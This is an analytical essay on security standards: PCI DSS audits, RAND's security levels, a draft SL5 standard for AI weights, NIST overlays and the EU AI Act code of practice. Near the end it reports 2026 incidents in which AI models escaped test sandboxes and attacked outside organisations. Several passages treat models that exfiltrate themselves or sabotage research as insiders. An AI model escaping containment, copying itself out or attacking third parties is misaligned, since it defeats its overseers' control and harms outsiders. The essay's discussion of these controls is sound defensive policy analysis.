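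The retailer might avoid most of this work by persuading its assessor that the program's instructions are themselves a configuration standard. Requirement 1.2.1 lets the company decide the content of the traffic rules, and its wording is close to its objective. The customized approach is more useful for requirements that are worded more narrowly.

The customized approach is unavailable for requirements with no stated objective, and companies that validate by questionnaire cannot use it unless they arrange a full assessment. A small merchant therefore has to implement the named controls, or a compensating control where it cannot meet one. The freedom to choose other controls goes mostly to companies that can afford to show that those controls work, whereas HIPAA gives the same freedom to a two-doctor clinic.

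### A flawed website and six scanners

A specific rule ought to be easy to audit. Rahaman and colleagues tested this by building an online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a scanner should have been able to detect over the internet. The scanning guidelines and the standard required a merchant to fix 26 of those 29 to pass.

They used six commercial scanning services, four of them approved by the Council. Each one scanned the site with all its flaws. The researchers then fixed only what that service insisted on and had it scan again, until it certified the site. All six did so while serious flaws remained:

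| Service | Approved by the Council | Price | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |

Scanners 1 and 4 had identical results because the cheaper service used the other's equipment. The merchant should have had to fix even the seven flaws that Scanner 2 left, including two login pages open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form.

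The services failed in two ways. First, they missed some flaws. Each sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests without finding the SQL injection, a type of flaw that is hard to detect from outside. Second, they passed flaws they had found. All six noticed that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, which the guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only two demanded a fix.

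In the database case, the criterion was clear and the scanners had the evidence, so better wording would not have helped. Rahaman and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the failure, since a strict scanning company may lose customers to a lenient one. The Council told the researchers that it warns or removes poor scanners and keeps changing the test sites it uses to approve scanners.

Precise criteria did let outsiders check the auditors' work, which is a large benefit. The researchers knew that each certificate was wrong because the guidelines specified what should fail. A similar experiment on HIPAA's requirement for an "equivalent" alternative could not be as clean, because a lenient assessor can always claim to have made a judgement.

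The researchers also tested 1,203 live shopping sites in 2019, using 17 tests light enough not to disrupt them. They found at least one flaw on 94% of the sites and a must-fix flaw on 86%. The database port was open to the internet on 59 sites, and 169 sites did not redirect visitors from unencrypted to encrypted pages.

The 86% figure should be read with caution. The most common must-fix flaw, found on 63% of the sites, was a missing check that scripts loaded from elsewhere had not been altered. Five of the six commercial services did not report this flaw, and the researchers rated it only medium severity in the live measurement. They also assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one. Some sites may have passed honestly and changed afterwards, and some banks may never have read the reports.

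Neither part of the study measured breaches, so it cannot show whether the standard reduces them. A flawed site may never be attacked, and it might have had more flaws without the standard. The study also left out on-site audits, which might catch much of what remote scans miss. Critics of PCI DSS often cite Target, which auditors certified in September 2013, shortly before thieves took data on 40 million cards. That breach shows that certification does not guarantee security, but measuring the standard's effect would require breach rates for similar merchants with and without it.

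Questionnaires are an even weaker check. The fullest version for merchants had 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31. They found no direct legal penalty for answering untruthfully, though a card brand might fine the merchant after a breach. Most small merchants' compliance with the 12 detailed requirements is therefore largely self-attested.

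### Security problems that survive full compliance

Critics of named controls often say that companies work through the list and stop thinking. Stevens and colleagues tested a version of this objection by assuming perfect compliance and looking for the security problems that would remain. Six researchers examined three standards line by line, logging each problem and rating its likelihood and severity:

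| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Rated high or extremely high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075, for federal tax data | 309 | 81 | 15 |
| PCI DSS version 3.2 | 851 | 46 | 8 |
| NERC CIP 007-6, for the electric grid | 79 | 21 | 5 |

They then put 49 of the 148 problems to four experts who worked with the standards. The experts confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected three. The payment card expert confirmed 18 of 20, while the grid expert, who had helped to write that industry's standards, confirmed one of nine and thought other parts of the grid rules reduced the risk. The sample favoured the problems the researchers considered most serious.

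Opponents of specific rules would have predicted a few of the problems, in which obeying a rule could make a company less secure. One payment card control restricted "CGI scripts", an old way of running programs on a web server, when many other programs could reach the same data. The tax standard still required people to change their passwords at fixed intervals, which encourages them to write passwords down. The IRS had copied this rule from guidance that NIST had since updated twice.

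But most of the 46 payment card problems had the opposite cause. In 29, the standard described a process in too little detail, and in 10 its wording was ambiguous. For example, it required companies to correct weaknesses found in a simulated attack but did not set a deadline or specify who was responsible. A more neutral text would have had more such gaps, so the study supports careful drafting and regular revision at least as much as open-ended rules.

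The study's main assumption, that organisations do no more than a standard requires, is also a strong one, since many do more. New York City's officials rejected two of the findings on tax data because their own practices already covered them. The assumption fits best where money is short or the penalty for a missed item is large. All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, and an assessor told the researchers that companies typically assign one or two people to repairs full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

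Version 4 is meant to discourage that habit. A company that misses a scheduled task must find out why, complete the task as soon as possible and keep a record, or it fails the requirement. The standard also lists changes that a company must evaluate as possibly "significant", including any new hardware or software in the systems that handle card data. This list, which HIPAA lacks, gives an assessor something to check, although the company still decides whether each change was significant.

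Stevens and colleagues found no established channel for reporting a defect in any of the three standards. They tried nine times to reach the IRS and got only automatic replies. A member of the payment card council passed their findings to the group drafting version 4, which replied that it had already extended the standard beyond the isolated part of a network that holds card data. The published text does less than that, because it still lets a company leave parts of its network out of the assessment, although the company must treat those parts as untrusted.

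## RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard: naming the controls for AI

Like merchants that accept card payments, frontier AI developers have much in common. They store model weights in very large files, run them on similar chips and face threats from many of the same thieves. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for protecting weights, with example controls for each. A task force of security engineers has since begun turning the highest level into a standard.

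### Five levels, each defined by an attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines the levels, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies. Each level has a benchmark, a list of controls that RAND estimates is the minimum for reaching it. The controls accumulate, so a developer at SL4 also needs everything listed for SL1 to SL3.

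| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
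| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output rate; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

The levels are technology-neutral targets, so any system that would probably stop a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee meets SL3. The benchmarks are much more technology-specific, but they are not binding, and RAND describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A developer may reach a level by other means, though RAND thinks a developer that falls well short of a benchmark probably falls short of the level too. The levels have since appeared in Europe's work on a code of practice for AI and in a proposed US regime.

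To match controls to attackers, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and planting job candidates. Experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each control to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the attackers at SL1 to SL3 but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

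RAND added lists of controls to the targets partly because general security frameworks increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements, and organisations differ widely on what is enough. RAND considers that reasonable when a company risks mainly its own money, but a problem when a theft could harm the wider public. HIPAA's scaling factors have the same weakness.

The lists of controls are less certain at the higher levels. Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 controls would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The definitions reflect this doubt by describing an SL4 system as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers and an SL5 system as one that could only "plausibly" be claimed to do so. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected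 it to need help from the national security community.

### A draft standard for the highest level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) begins the work RAND said was still missing. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. The task force's technical group of about 100 people includes engineers from frontier laboratories, government security specialists and people from data centre companies. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that they do not necessarily endorse the whole draft.

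The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore mainly covers things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

The draft SL5 standard is designed to defend against a state operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main intended user is a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more for internal research than for sale. Such a laboratory could use the draft's network even though it has no connection to the outside world and so cannot serve the public.

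RAND's report covered only the theft of model weights. Thiergart and colleagues also cover research secrets, the data that goes into models and their output, and they aim to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. They treat a model that tries to sabotage research or exfiltrate itself as a kind of insider, but leave specific defences against this threat for a later version.

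Research secrets may need a different approach. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five separate levels for them, partly because somebody can pass on a valuable idea in a short conversation, which limits on network traffic would not prevent.

### Filling in the blanks of a government catalogue

Thiergart and colleagues built the draft on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. Many entries contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, one requires access control vestibules, which are small lobbies with interlocking doors, at locations the organisation chooses. An overlay is a document that fills in these blanks and adds guidance for a particular use. The SL5 overlay requires vestibules at every entrance to an area where protected information may be processed or stored.

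The draft's building requirements draw on US intelligence rules for rooms used to handle secret material. Walls, floors and ceilings must be continuous, rooms must be shielded against radio emissions, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Under most of the supply chain entries, developers apply existing NIST guidance. Developers already using the catalogue can see what SL5 would add, and the task force did not have to write a complete standard from scratch.

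The additions for AI are mostly in the guidance attached to general controls:

| Control in the catalogue | What the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|
| Malicious code protection | Developers treat poisoned training data, and prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions, as malicious code |
| Information flow enforcement | All outside data waits in a separate area until it passes screening |
| Hardware-enforced separation | The AI chip controls access to its own memory, and the host computer cannot override it |
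| Code authentication | AI chips run only signed code, and an attacker must not be able to combine approved operations to leak data |
| Prevention of exfiltration | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights |

These systems sit in what the draft calls Weight Enclaves, each an isolated part of the network inside a single building. Researchers may not write and run code interactively there, and everything they run there must first be tested and signed. Riskier experiments run elsewhere on the network, without direct access to the weights.

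Some of the additions specify controls that nobody yet knows how to build well. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening for poisoned data is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so they require developers to isolate the data, screen it and invest in research. An auditor could confirm that a developer has a screening system, but that would be weak evidence that the training data was clean.

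The draft also leaves several large decisions open:

- The developer decides which of its models are capable enough to need SL5 protection.
- Where the draft gives no value for a blank, the developer chooses one.
- The authors do not know whether private background checks are enough without government help.
- They have not settled how much shielding the equipment racks need, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.
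- The company's own security chief or site security manager certifies the buildings.

The last of these, replacing government accreditation with private self-certification, may matter most. The draft's appendix raises the question of whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. It resembles the self-attestation that failed among US defence contractors, who also had named controls to follow.

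### One control for weights, from goal to evidence

The cap on outgoing data shows how a technology-neutral target becomes a requirement that somebody can inspect. SL5's definition sets the goal that a top-priority state operation should fail to get the weights. Control SC-7(10) in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to prevent the exfiltration (unauthorised removal) of information and to test for it at intervals the organisation sets. Apart from the testing, this control still specifies only an outcome.

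Thiergart and colleagues then name a means. Hardware must limit the rate at which data leaves a Weight Enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. The time T needed to send a file of size S at a maximum rate R is:

T = S / R

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. A cap of one megabit per second would stretch this to about 185 days, but would still let the enclave send out roughly 20,000 words of plain text a second, enough for 1,000 AI agents writing 20 words a second each.

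The draft sets no figure for the cap and lists specific thresholds among its open questions. Developers are expected to calibrate the cap so that theft is infeasible "within acceptable time scales". In the example, 185 days looks too short against an attacker prepared to spend years. A cap of 0.1 megabits per second would extend this to about five years but leave room for only 100 of the agents. A developer can ease this trade-off by sending out less data, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary.

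The draft has no assessment procedure for the cap, but an assessor could reasonably ask for:

- a plan of every connection leaving the enclave, to compare with the cables in the room;
- the limiter's design, to check that software cannot raise the cap;
- results of tests in which engineers try to send data faster than the cap allows;
- the size of each protected model and the calculation behind the cap;
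- records of encrypted drives carried out of the enclave, since the draft permits larger transfers only by that route.

An assessor could check most of this by measurement, which is much better than asking whether the developer took reasonable care. The calculation needs more judgement, because the assessor would have to decide whether the developer should have allowed for two faster kinds of theft. A thief might settle for a compressed copy a quarter of the size, which would cut the time from 185 days to about 46. If a developer keeps the same weights in three enclaves, a thief could take a different third from each and finish in about 62 days.

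RAND also reports a heated debate about hardware limits on output rate, which it lists at SL4. Some experts called the limits incredibly useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. Their value probably depends on how much data a developer needs to send out, so a cap that suits an internal research model could be unworkable for one that serves millions of customers.

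The draft's check on new AI chips is more clear-cut because its tests have fairly plain pass-or-fail results. Before accepting a delivery, the developer must test a sample to verify that the host computer cannot read protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity cryptographically and that it rejects unsigned code. The tests give less assurance about chips outside the sample, and an attacker with $1 billion might tamper with only a few.

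### The case for measurable properties

Gekker and colleagues want AI security standards generally to move in this direction. They favour measurable requirements for encryption, access controls and network segmentation over vague requirements to "adequately protect" weights. For monitoring, a standard would specify how quickly a system must detect an attack, how many false alarms it may raise and how much of the network it must cover. They also want standards writers to establish what SL3 to SL5 concretely require and how an organisation can verify its compliance.

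They argue that without common standards, every hospital, bank or laboratory has to work out for itself what secure AI means, which duplicates effort and leaves gaps. They also argue that requirements should follow from how the systems work. The bandwidth cap does this because it relies on the large size of model weights, a property that a patient's medical record doesn't share.

Lead times are another reason for specificity, and perhaps the strongest for SL5. Designers must build security features into a chip before manufacture, which takes years, and a developer cannot add them to chips it has already bought. Designers therefore need a specific requirement, such as that the chip control access to its own memory, rather than a general duty to take reasonable measures. Such a requirement can still leave the developer free to choose the supplier.

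Gekker and colleagues recommend regular review with developers, researchers and the staff who deal with new attacks, rather than a fixed checklist. They also recommend rules for handling threats that the current text does not cover. Their proposal is therefore closer to the payment card standard, with its numbered versions, than to TSA's first pipeline directive.

Participants in the *AI Security Priorities* exercise ranked AI security standards seventh for cost-effectiveness but left them out of the ten most important priorities. Irregular, which employs three of the paper's authors, could profit from new standards as well as from audits. Independent reviewers checked the recommendations for such influence. Support from RAND, the SL5 Task Force and *AI Security Priorities* should not be counted as three independent opinions, because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both RAND's report and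 *AI Security Priorities*, and the SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from three of the latter paper's other authors.

### What specific controls could cost

The most immediate burden is the money and staff that an SL5 site requires. It needs shielded rooms, pairs of encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between buildings, and chips with features that current products only partly provide. Nobody may be alone in the protected areas, and anyone without the highest internal clearance needs an escort. The draft doesn't estimate the total cost, but the fifty-person laboratory in the earlier example could hardly staff such a site, let alone build it.

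The levels do not vary with a developer's size. This makes sense for security, but it could leave the most dangerous models to the few firms that can pay, or to governments. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level, which would spread some of the cost.

A second danger is fixing a design too early, as with the draft's rule that each enclave stay in one building. Many developers might prefer to train a model across several sites, but under the draft they would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that training could work by exchanging updates this way once a day. They are unsure whether long-distance links can be made safe against states, and invite evidence that might change the requirement. If such links did prove safe, a company that had already built one enormous site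 to comply could not easily benefit.

Chips pose a similar problem. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the host computer's processor, and the commercial threat model excludes physical attacks. The draft calls for the AI chip to control isolation itself, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. It also mentions an alternative for one part of the problem, in which developers verify that certain bundles of operations cannot leak data and run only those. If a standard required either approach now, chip makers might stop working on the other before anyone knew which was better.

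Some controls also depend on features of today's models and data centres. The bandwidth cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the data centre. RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models took up terabytes and would grow. If an equally concerning future model took up only 20 gigabytes, a thief could copy it through the one-megabit-per-second cap in under two days. Thiergart and colleagues anticipate this and require alternative controls when the assumption fails, but they do not name any.

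Attackers' capabilities will also change. RAND's ratings describe what each class of attacker could do in 2024, and Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. A developer that completed the SL3 list that year might no longer withstand a criminal group using current AI tools. It would then no longer be at SL3, even with every control on the list in place, and a regulator that had copied the list into law without the definition would have no way to object.

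Specific wording is easiest to defend at SL1 and SL2, where experts agree on the controls and many companies already use them. SL5 most needs early detail because its lead times are long, but experts agree much less on what that detail should be. Requirements that state what chips must do, and leave the design to manufacturers, would reduce the risk of requiring a poor design. The SL5 draft takes this approach in several places.

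### NIST's overlays and its AI profile

NIST is adapting its general guidance to AI, mostly for organisations that use AI. It is developing a series of overlays for the 800-53 catalogue and a profile based on its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. Neither was final in late 2026.

NIST (2026) set out its method for the overlays in an annotated outline that January. NIST starts with a published list of attacks on AI and matches each to controls in the catalogue. It assumes that the organisation already has the standard set of controls for systems of moderate impact, then adjusts individual controls for AI. An adjustment can change the requirement, fill in a detail the catalogue leaves blank, or add to the explanatory discussion.

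So far, all 11 sample controls in the outline have new discussion, one has a filled-in blank, and none has a changed requirement. The filled-in blank specifies that an organisation should scan for known vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk.

The outline also covers SC-7(10), the control behind the SL5 bandwidth cap, but NIST interprets it very differently. It suggests testing whether attackers can extract private data or details of a model by using it, and proposes no bandwidth cap or fixed testing interval. The outline's two examples are software that predicts when machines will break down and software that screens job applicants, neither of which would justify an isolated building. The same sentence in the catalogue thus supports both advice for an ordinary employer and a demanding hardware requirement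 for a frontier laboratory.

The overlay that matters most for weights is the one for AI developers, planned as the fourth of five reports. NIST (2025) proposes that this overlay link the catalogue to the agency's existing guidance on secure software development and on misuse of powerful models. The work is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and later moved the date to between April and June 2026. When NIST last updated its page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026, the January outline was still its latest document. NIST renamed the page because a September executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

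NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preliminary draft, is more outcome-based, arranging its guidance by the results that the general framework asks organisations to achieve. It covers securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026 and was still reviewing comments that November, according to its *Cyber AI Profile* page.

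Both documents will be guidance, and organisations may adopt whichever parts of the overlays they find useful. The documents could still gain legal force if a legislature or regulator referred to them, as a few US states do with the payment card standard. A frontier developer that wants a government overlay written for its own systems currently has to wait for the fourth report, which NIST plans to finish in 2027 if it has the resources.

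## The EU code of practice: a stated security goal and replaceable measures

NIST's guidance for AI developers is voluntary and unfinished, but companies that offer the most capable models in Europe already have a legal duty to secure them. The EU's AI Act states this duty in a single clause, and a voluntary code of practice provides the detail. The code lists particular controls but lets companies that sign it replace them.

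### One clause in the AI Act

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* extends this, if appropriate, to the model's entire lifecycle. The recital also suggests broad means, such as security policies and access controls, but Article 55, the binding clause, names none and does not define "adequate". Article 55 gives even less detail than the reasonable-measures draft, which mentions the company's size and risk.

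The duty applies to models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does. The experts who led the drafting of the code's security chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the threshold might soon cover many more.

Article 15 separately requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to resist attempts to alter their use, output or performance. It mentions kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but lets the provider choose the defences. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The duty to protect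 general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, as originally scheduled.

### The attackers a company must plan for

The code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, gives the word "adequate" a more definite meaning. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company may also comply by other means.

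Each signatory must write a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defences should withstand. According to the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the goal must cover at least three groups:

- **Outside attackers who do not work for a state.** The code defines these as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the target.
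- **Insiders.** These include senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies, as well as AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.
- **Other attackers the company expects**, given what its models can do now and are likely to do later.

This is a version of the attacker draft with a minimum. A signatory can set a higher security goal than stopping the ten professionals but not a lower one, and the goal must also cover theft by its own models.

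RAND's security levels came up during the drafting, but the final text does not require any particular level. It mentions RAND's report once, as an example of guidance that a signatory can compare its defences with. The levels still influenced the code, whose description of an outside attacker closely matches RAND's description of the criminal groups at SL3, with the budget in euros instead of dollars. The code's minimum security goal is therefore roughly equivalent to SL3.

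The code puts state attacks in the third group, so a company must plan for them only if it expects them. A frontier model developer could hardly claim that it doesn't expect them. But the code does not specify how strong a state operation the company should be able to stop, and the gap between RAND's SL4 and SL5 shows how much that matters.

### Twenty-five objectives with a measure for each

An appendix to the code lists 25 security objectives in five groups. Each objective comes with one or more measures for achieving it.

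| Group | Objectives | Example of an objective | Measure listed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Reduce the risk that attackers exploit software flaws | Regular updates and patches |
| Protection of weights | 6 | Prevent unauthorised access to weights in use | Confidential computing, as appropriate |
| Interfaces to the weights | 4 | Reduce the risk that weights leak out | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output rate |
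| Insider threats | 4 | Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes, which isolate the model from other systems |
| Assurance | 7 | Validate the defences against insiders | Periodic integrity tests of staff |

Some of the measures are specific. Encryption must have at least 256-bit security, and the company must check at least every six months who is authorised to access the weights. Others are loose, such as the limit on output rate, for which the code sets no figure. The list goes somewhat beyond what the minimum goal would suggest, because RAND placed hardware limits on output and confidential computing at SL4. However, the code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate".

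A company may introduce the measures in stages as its model becomes more capable. It must keep protecting the weights until it securely deletes them or publishes them for download.

### Replacing a listed measure

A signatory may depart from any of the listed measures, for example because of how its organisation or computer systems work. It must then use an alternative that achieves the same objective, and justify the alternative in the Model Report that it gives the AI Office. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

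The code is stricter than HIPAA in one respect, because HIPAA sometimes lets a clinic do without a measure if it finds both the measure and its alternatives unreasonable, and the code does not. The code is closer to the payment card industry's customized approach, but that approach requires an assessor to test the substitute every year. Under the code, the company writes its own justification, and the code requires no outside testing.

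The objectives also set different standards for a substitute measure. Seven call for the "prevention" of something, such as unauthorised copying of weights. Eight call only for the "reduction" of a risk, and almost any sensible measure reduces a risk a little. Reviewers therefore need the Security Goal as a stricter test. They can ask whether ten professionals with €1 million would get past the substitute, which is a much better question than whether it is "equivalent". The code's interpretation clause also requires signatories to read every measure in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk. This should help against the kind of literal reading that defeated HHS in the M.D. Anderson case, though no court has tested the clause.

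### What a signatory might write about encryption

One listed measure requires a company to encrypt its model weights in storage and in transit, and to keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip attached to a single computer. The stated objective is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights while they are stored or moved.

Suppose a developer keeps copies of its weights on thousands of servers in two data centres. It encrypts them all as the code asks, but it would rather hold the keys in a few hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant machines that serve a whole network. Its Model Report would then need to contain:

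1. The Security Goal. The developer names the ten-person group, insiders, its own models, and the routine operations of state-backed hackers.
2. The measures in place. It describes the encryption, the two data centres and the security modules.
3. An explanation of how these measures meet the goal, and how far they follow international standards or other guidance. It could point out that two employees must approve any change to who can use a key.
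4. A justification for the departure. It argues that a thief who carried off a server would get no master key with it, and that staff can cut off a suspect server at once.

The AI Office would probably accept this, since many banks protect their keys in a similar way. It would have good reason to reject a developer that left its weights unencrypted and relied on locked rooms, because an insider with a pass could walk in. The two-doctor clinic made a similar choice in 2005, but the HIPAA rule did not specify an attacker.

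To check the developer's account, the AI Office could ask the developer for its registry of everywhere the weights are stored, the logs of the security modules and the reasoning behind the decision. Signatories must keep track of their security measures and key decisions so that they can provide this information on request. The Model Report must also include any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. But a signatory needs such a review only if its own expertise is inadequate, and then only "as appropriate", so there may be no report.

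The wording of the encryption measure is also flawed. The measure requires that the weights are "always" encrypted in transit and storage "as appropriate", so a developer with one unencrypted copy could argue that "as appropriate" allows it.

### When the description has to change

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a material change has undermined its case for the model's risks being acceptable. The update must cover the security measures as well as the model. The code gives examples of such grounds, including new capabilities from further training, access to new tools, and serious incidents. How this works depends on what the developer changes:

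| Change at the developer | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| Further training makes the model much better at hacking | A new risk assessment and an updated report, both finished before the new version goes on the market |
| Staff find a serious flaw in the security modules | A review of the company's overall safety framework if its defences have become materially less effective, and probably an updated report |
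| The developer moves the same model to a third data centre | Nothing specific, unless the developer believes that the move undermines its case |

For its most capable models, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, even if the servers, staff and key system all have. The update rules therefore track changes in the model much more closely than changes in its security. TSA's pipeline directive, by contrast, requires an operator to report lasting changes to its approved security measures.

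The reports can also arrive after a model's release. A signatory normally provides the Model Report by the time it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send a short interim report first and provide the rest, including the description of security measures, up to 15 business days later. A company that released a new version every three weeks could therefore release the next one before the AI Office had read how the company protected the previous one.

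### Concessions for small firms and weaker models

A fifty-person laboratory with a very dangerous model gets little relief under the code. Smaller companies may put less detail in their Model Reports, to the extent their size requires. They may also assign risk oversight to one board member, where a large company would use a committee. But none of these concessions lowers the Security Goal or removes a security objective, since the code sets the required protection by risk.

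A larger exemption lifts the security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. A company's security duties for an older model can therefore end when somebody else publishes the weights of a better one, without anyone amending the code. The code does not specify how to compare two models that are good at different things. If a model were worse in general but unusually good at designing proteins, for example, its developer would have to decide whether it was exempt.

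### Who signed, and what the AI Office can do

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

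Companies that refuse to sign the code still have the legal duty. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in dealings with the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies either to have signed or to be complying with the code's chapters in another way.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025).

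The Commission's power to evaluate models seems better suited to checking safety than security. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedure, which requires a company to give the Commission technical access to a model. An expert can use this access to test what the model can do, but not to find out who can enter the server room, so the AI Office depends mainly on documents for that.

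It also has few people to read them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The code's drafters had called for a safety unit of 100. If they were right that the code covers 5 to 15 companies, there would still be about two to seven staff per company. That is a far higher ratio than HHS has for HIPAA, although only some of the 36 are likely to be security specialists.

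### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model. She did not name the developers. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

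Two sets of incidents that summer presented a more difficult case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, while Claude reached the internet because Irregular, a company helping with the tests, had misconfigured them.

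In these incidents, models attacked outsiders, and the reports do not describe any theft of weights. But both companies used isolated test environments, much like the sandboxes that the code lists among its recommended measures, and the isolation failed. An inspector who only confirmed that a sandbox existed would have missed the problem in both cases.

The Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for details in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not fined anyone under these rules by then.

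Which models the security duty covers is in dispute. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market. This reading covers the Hugging Face attack, but it may not cover the theft of an unreleased model from a laboratory in California, at least until somebody uses the copy in Europe. The code requires protection throughout development, but signing it was voluntary.

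### Too detailed or too loose

Companies that think the code is too detailed can cite measures that name a particular chip or network protocol. The drafters had already partly addressed this complaint. LexisNexis (2025) reported that the third draft, in March 2025, replaced prescriptive rules with expected results and dropped key performance indicators. The final text still sets a minimum encryption strength, which HHS refused to do in 2003.

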